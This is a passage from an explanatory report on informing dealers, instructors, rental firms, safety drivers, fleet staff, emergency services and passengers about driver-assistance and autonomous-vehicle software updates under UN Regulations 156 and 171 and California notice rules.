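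Both the Chinese draft and Regulation 171 provide for withholding a feature from a driver. The draft would disable the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated lapses by the driver, according to China Services Info's *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*. Under Regulation 171, if a driver ignores warnings long enough to trigger the car's emergency response more than once, she cannot use the system again until she restarts the car. These rules penalize inattention, but the same mechanism could withhold a changed feature from a driver until she has learned about the change.

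### Dealers, instructors, rental firms and safety drivers

Dealers are often the first people in a position to teach a new owner about driver assistance, but many don't. Boelhouwer and colleagues cite research in which at least a quarter of drivers who bought a car with driver assistance heard nothing about it from the salesperson. In California, the maker must give the dealer recommended wording for the notice before delivering the car, as California DMV's *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains. If the car sits unsold for three months and its software updates during that time, the wording may describe a release the car no longer runs. A dealer could avoid this by printing the notice on the day of sale, using the release number on the car's screen.

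The law firm Foley, in *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023*, advises dealers to make sure that owners of upgraded vehicles get notices too. Dealers can do this when they install the update, but they may not know about an update sent over a mobile network. In that case, the maker has to notify the owner directly and should brief the dealer beforehand.

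Driving instructors have no such channel. Under Regulation 156, an instructor counts as a user if she owns or operates the car. If she teaches in a pupil's car, the notice may go only to the pupil's parents. She can use the free material that Regulation 171 requires, and she should check before the lesson that its release number matches the one on the screen.

An instructor can also arrange her course so that updates affect less of it. Merriman and colleagues divide the decision to switch automation on into three tasks: scanning the road, identifying hazards, and using knowledge of the system to judge whether it can handle them. The first two stay the same from one release to the next. If she teaches the third in a separate lesson for each model and release, she only has to replace that lesson after an update.

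Rental cars change drivers often, so a notice that appears once after installation reaches only the first customer. Staff could reset the notice at each handover, or the car could reset it whenever a new phone connects. A California notice would go to the rental firm's office rather than to the driver, because the firm owns the car. Customers in a hurry at an airport will not sit through a long tutorial, so the firm might leave lane centring off until the customer asks for it and watches a short clip.

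Safety drivers are easier to reach because they are employees. Their company can brief them before a shift, show them recordings of the new failures and refuse to assign them a car until they pass a check. It should do this before the first stage of a release, when the software is least familiar. During a staged release, a driver may use cars that behave differently on the same day. Putting a card on the dashboard with the release number and its two or three important differences would help, as would keeping each driver on one release until the rollout is complete.

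Old course material needs the same care as old software. Each slide, video and test question should carry the releases and hardware it applies to, and one person should be responsible for checking the list whenever a release changes what a driver must do. That person then:

1. marks the affected items and blocks them for cars that have the new release
2. sends the replacement to everyone who teaches from the old version, and asks them to confirm that they have received it
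3. collects or destroys printed copies
4. sits in on a few lessons to find out what instructors are actually teaching

The old training material should remain available after an update is released, while some cars still run the old software. An instructor whose pupil has postponed the update needs the lesson for the old version, and everyone may need it again if the update is rolled back.

### Who takes the driver's place in a driverless fleet

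Even a driverless fleet has people to inform under Regulation 156, because fleet staff and the manufacturer's own employees count as users. A company that both develops and operates the cars, as Waymo does, could satisfy the wording by informing itself, but in practice the people on shift need to know what has changed.

Remote assistants need to know which questions they will get from cars running the new release, what the camera view may leave out, and what the car will do with each answer. In January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. If an update makes cars request help with school buses more often, or rely more heavily on the answer, assistants should practise on recorded requests before the release goes out. While two releases are in service, assistants' screens should also show which one each car is running.

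Other staff need different information. Dispatchers need to know whether the vehicles' permitted roads or weather conditions have changed, and roadside crews need to know how to move a stopped car. Trainers need all of this information in time to revise their courses. An operator could make one manager responsible for confirming that each group is ready, with the authority to stop the update from going to more vehicles until they are.

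Police officers and firefighters are not users under Regulation 156 unless they own or operate the vehicle, so its duty to make information available does not cover them. They may still have to stop a driverless car, keep it away from a fire or move it out of an ambulance's path. The operator should tell a named contact at each service about changes early enough for that person to brief every shift. It would be better still to keep the emergency procedure the same through every release, since a firefighter may deal with such a car only once a year, and to hold joint practice on any change to the procedure before the cars receive the update.

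Passengers need to know about changes to what they can do themselves, such as asking the car to stop or calling for help. The passenger is different on every trip, so the car has to explain this at the start of each ride rather than once after the update.
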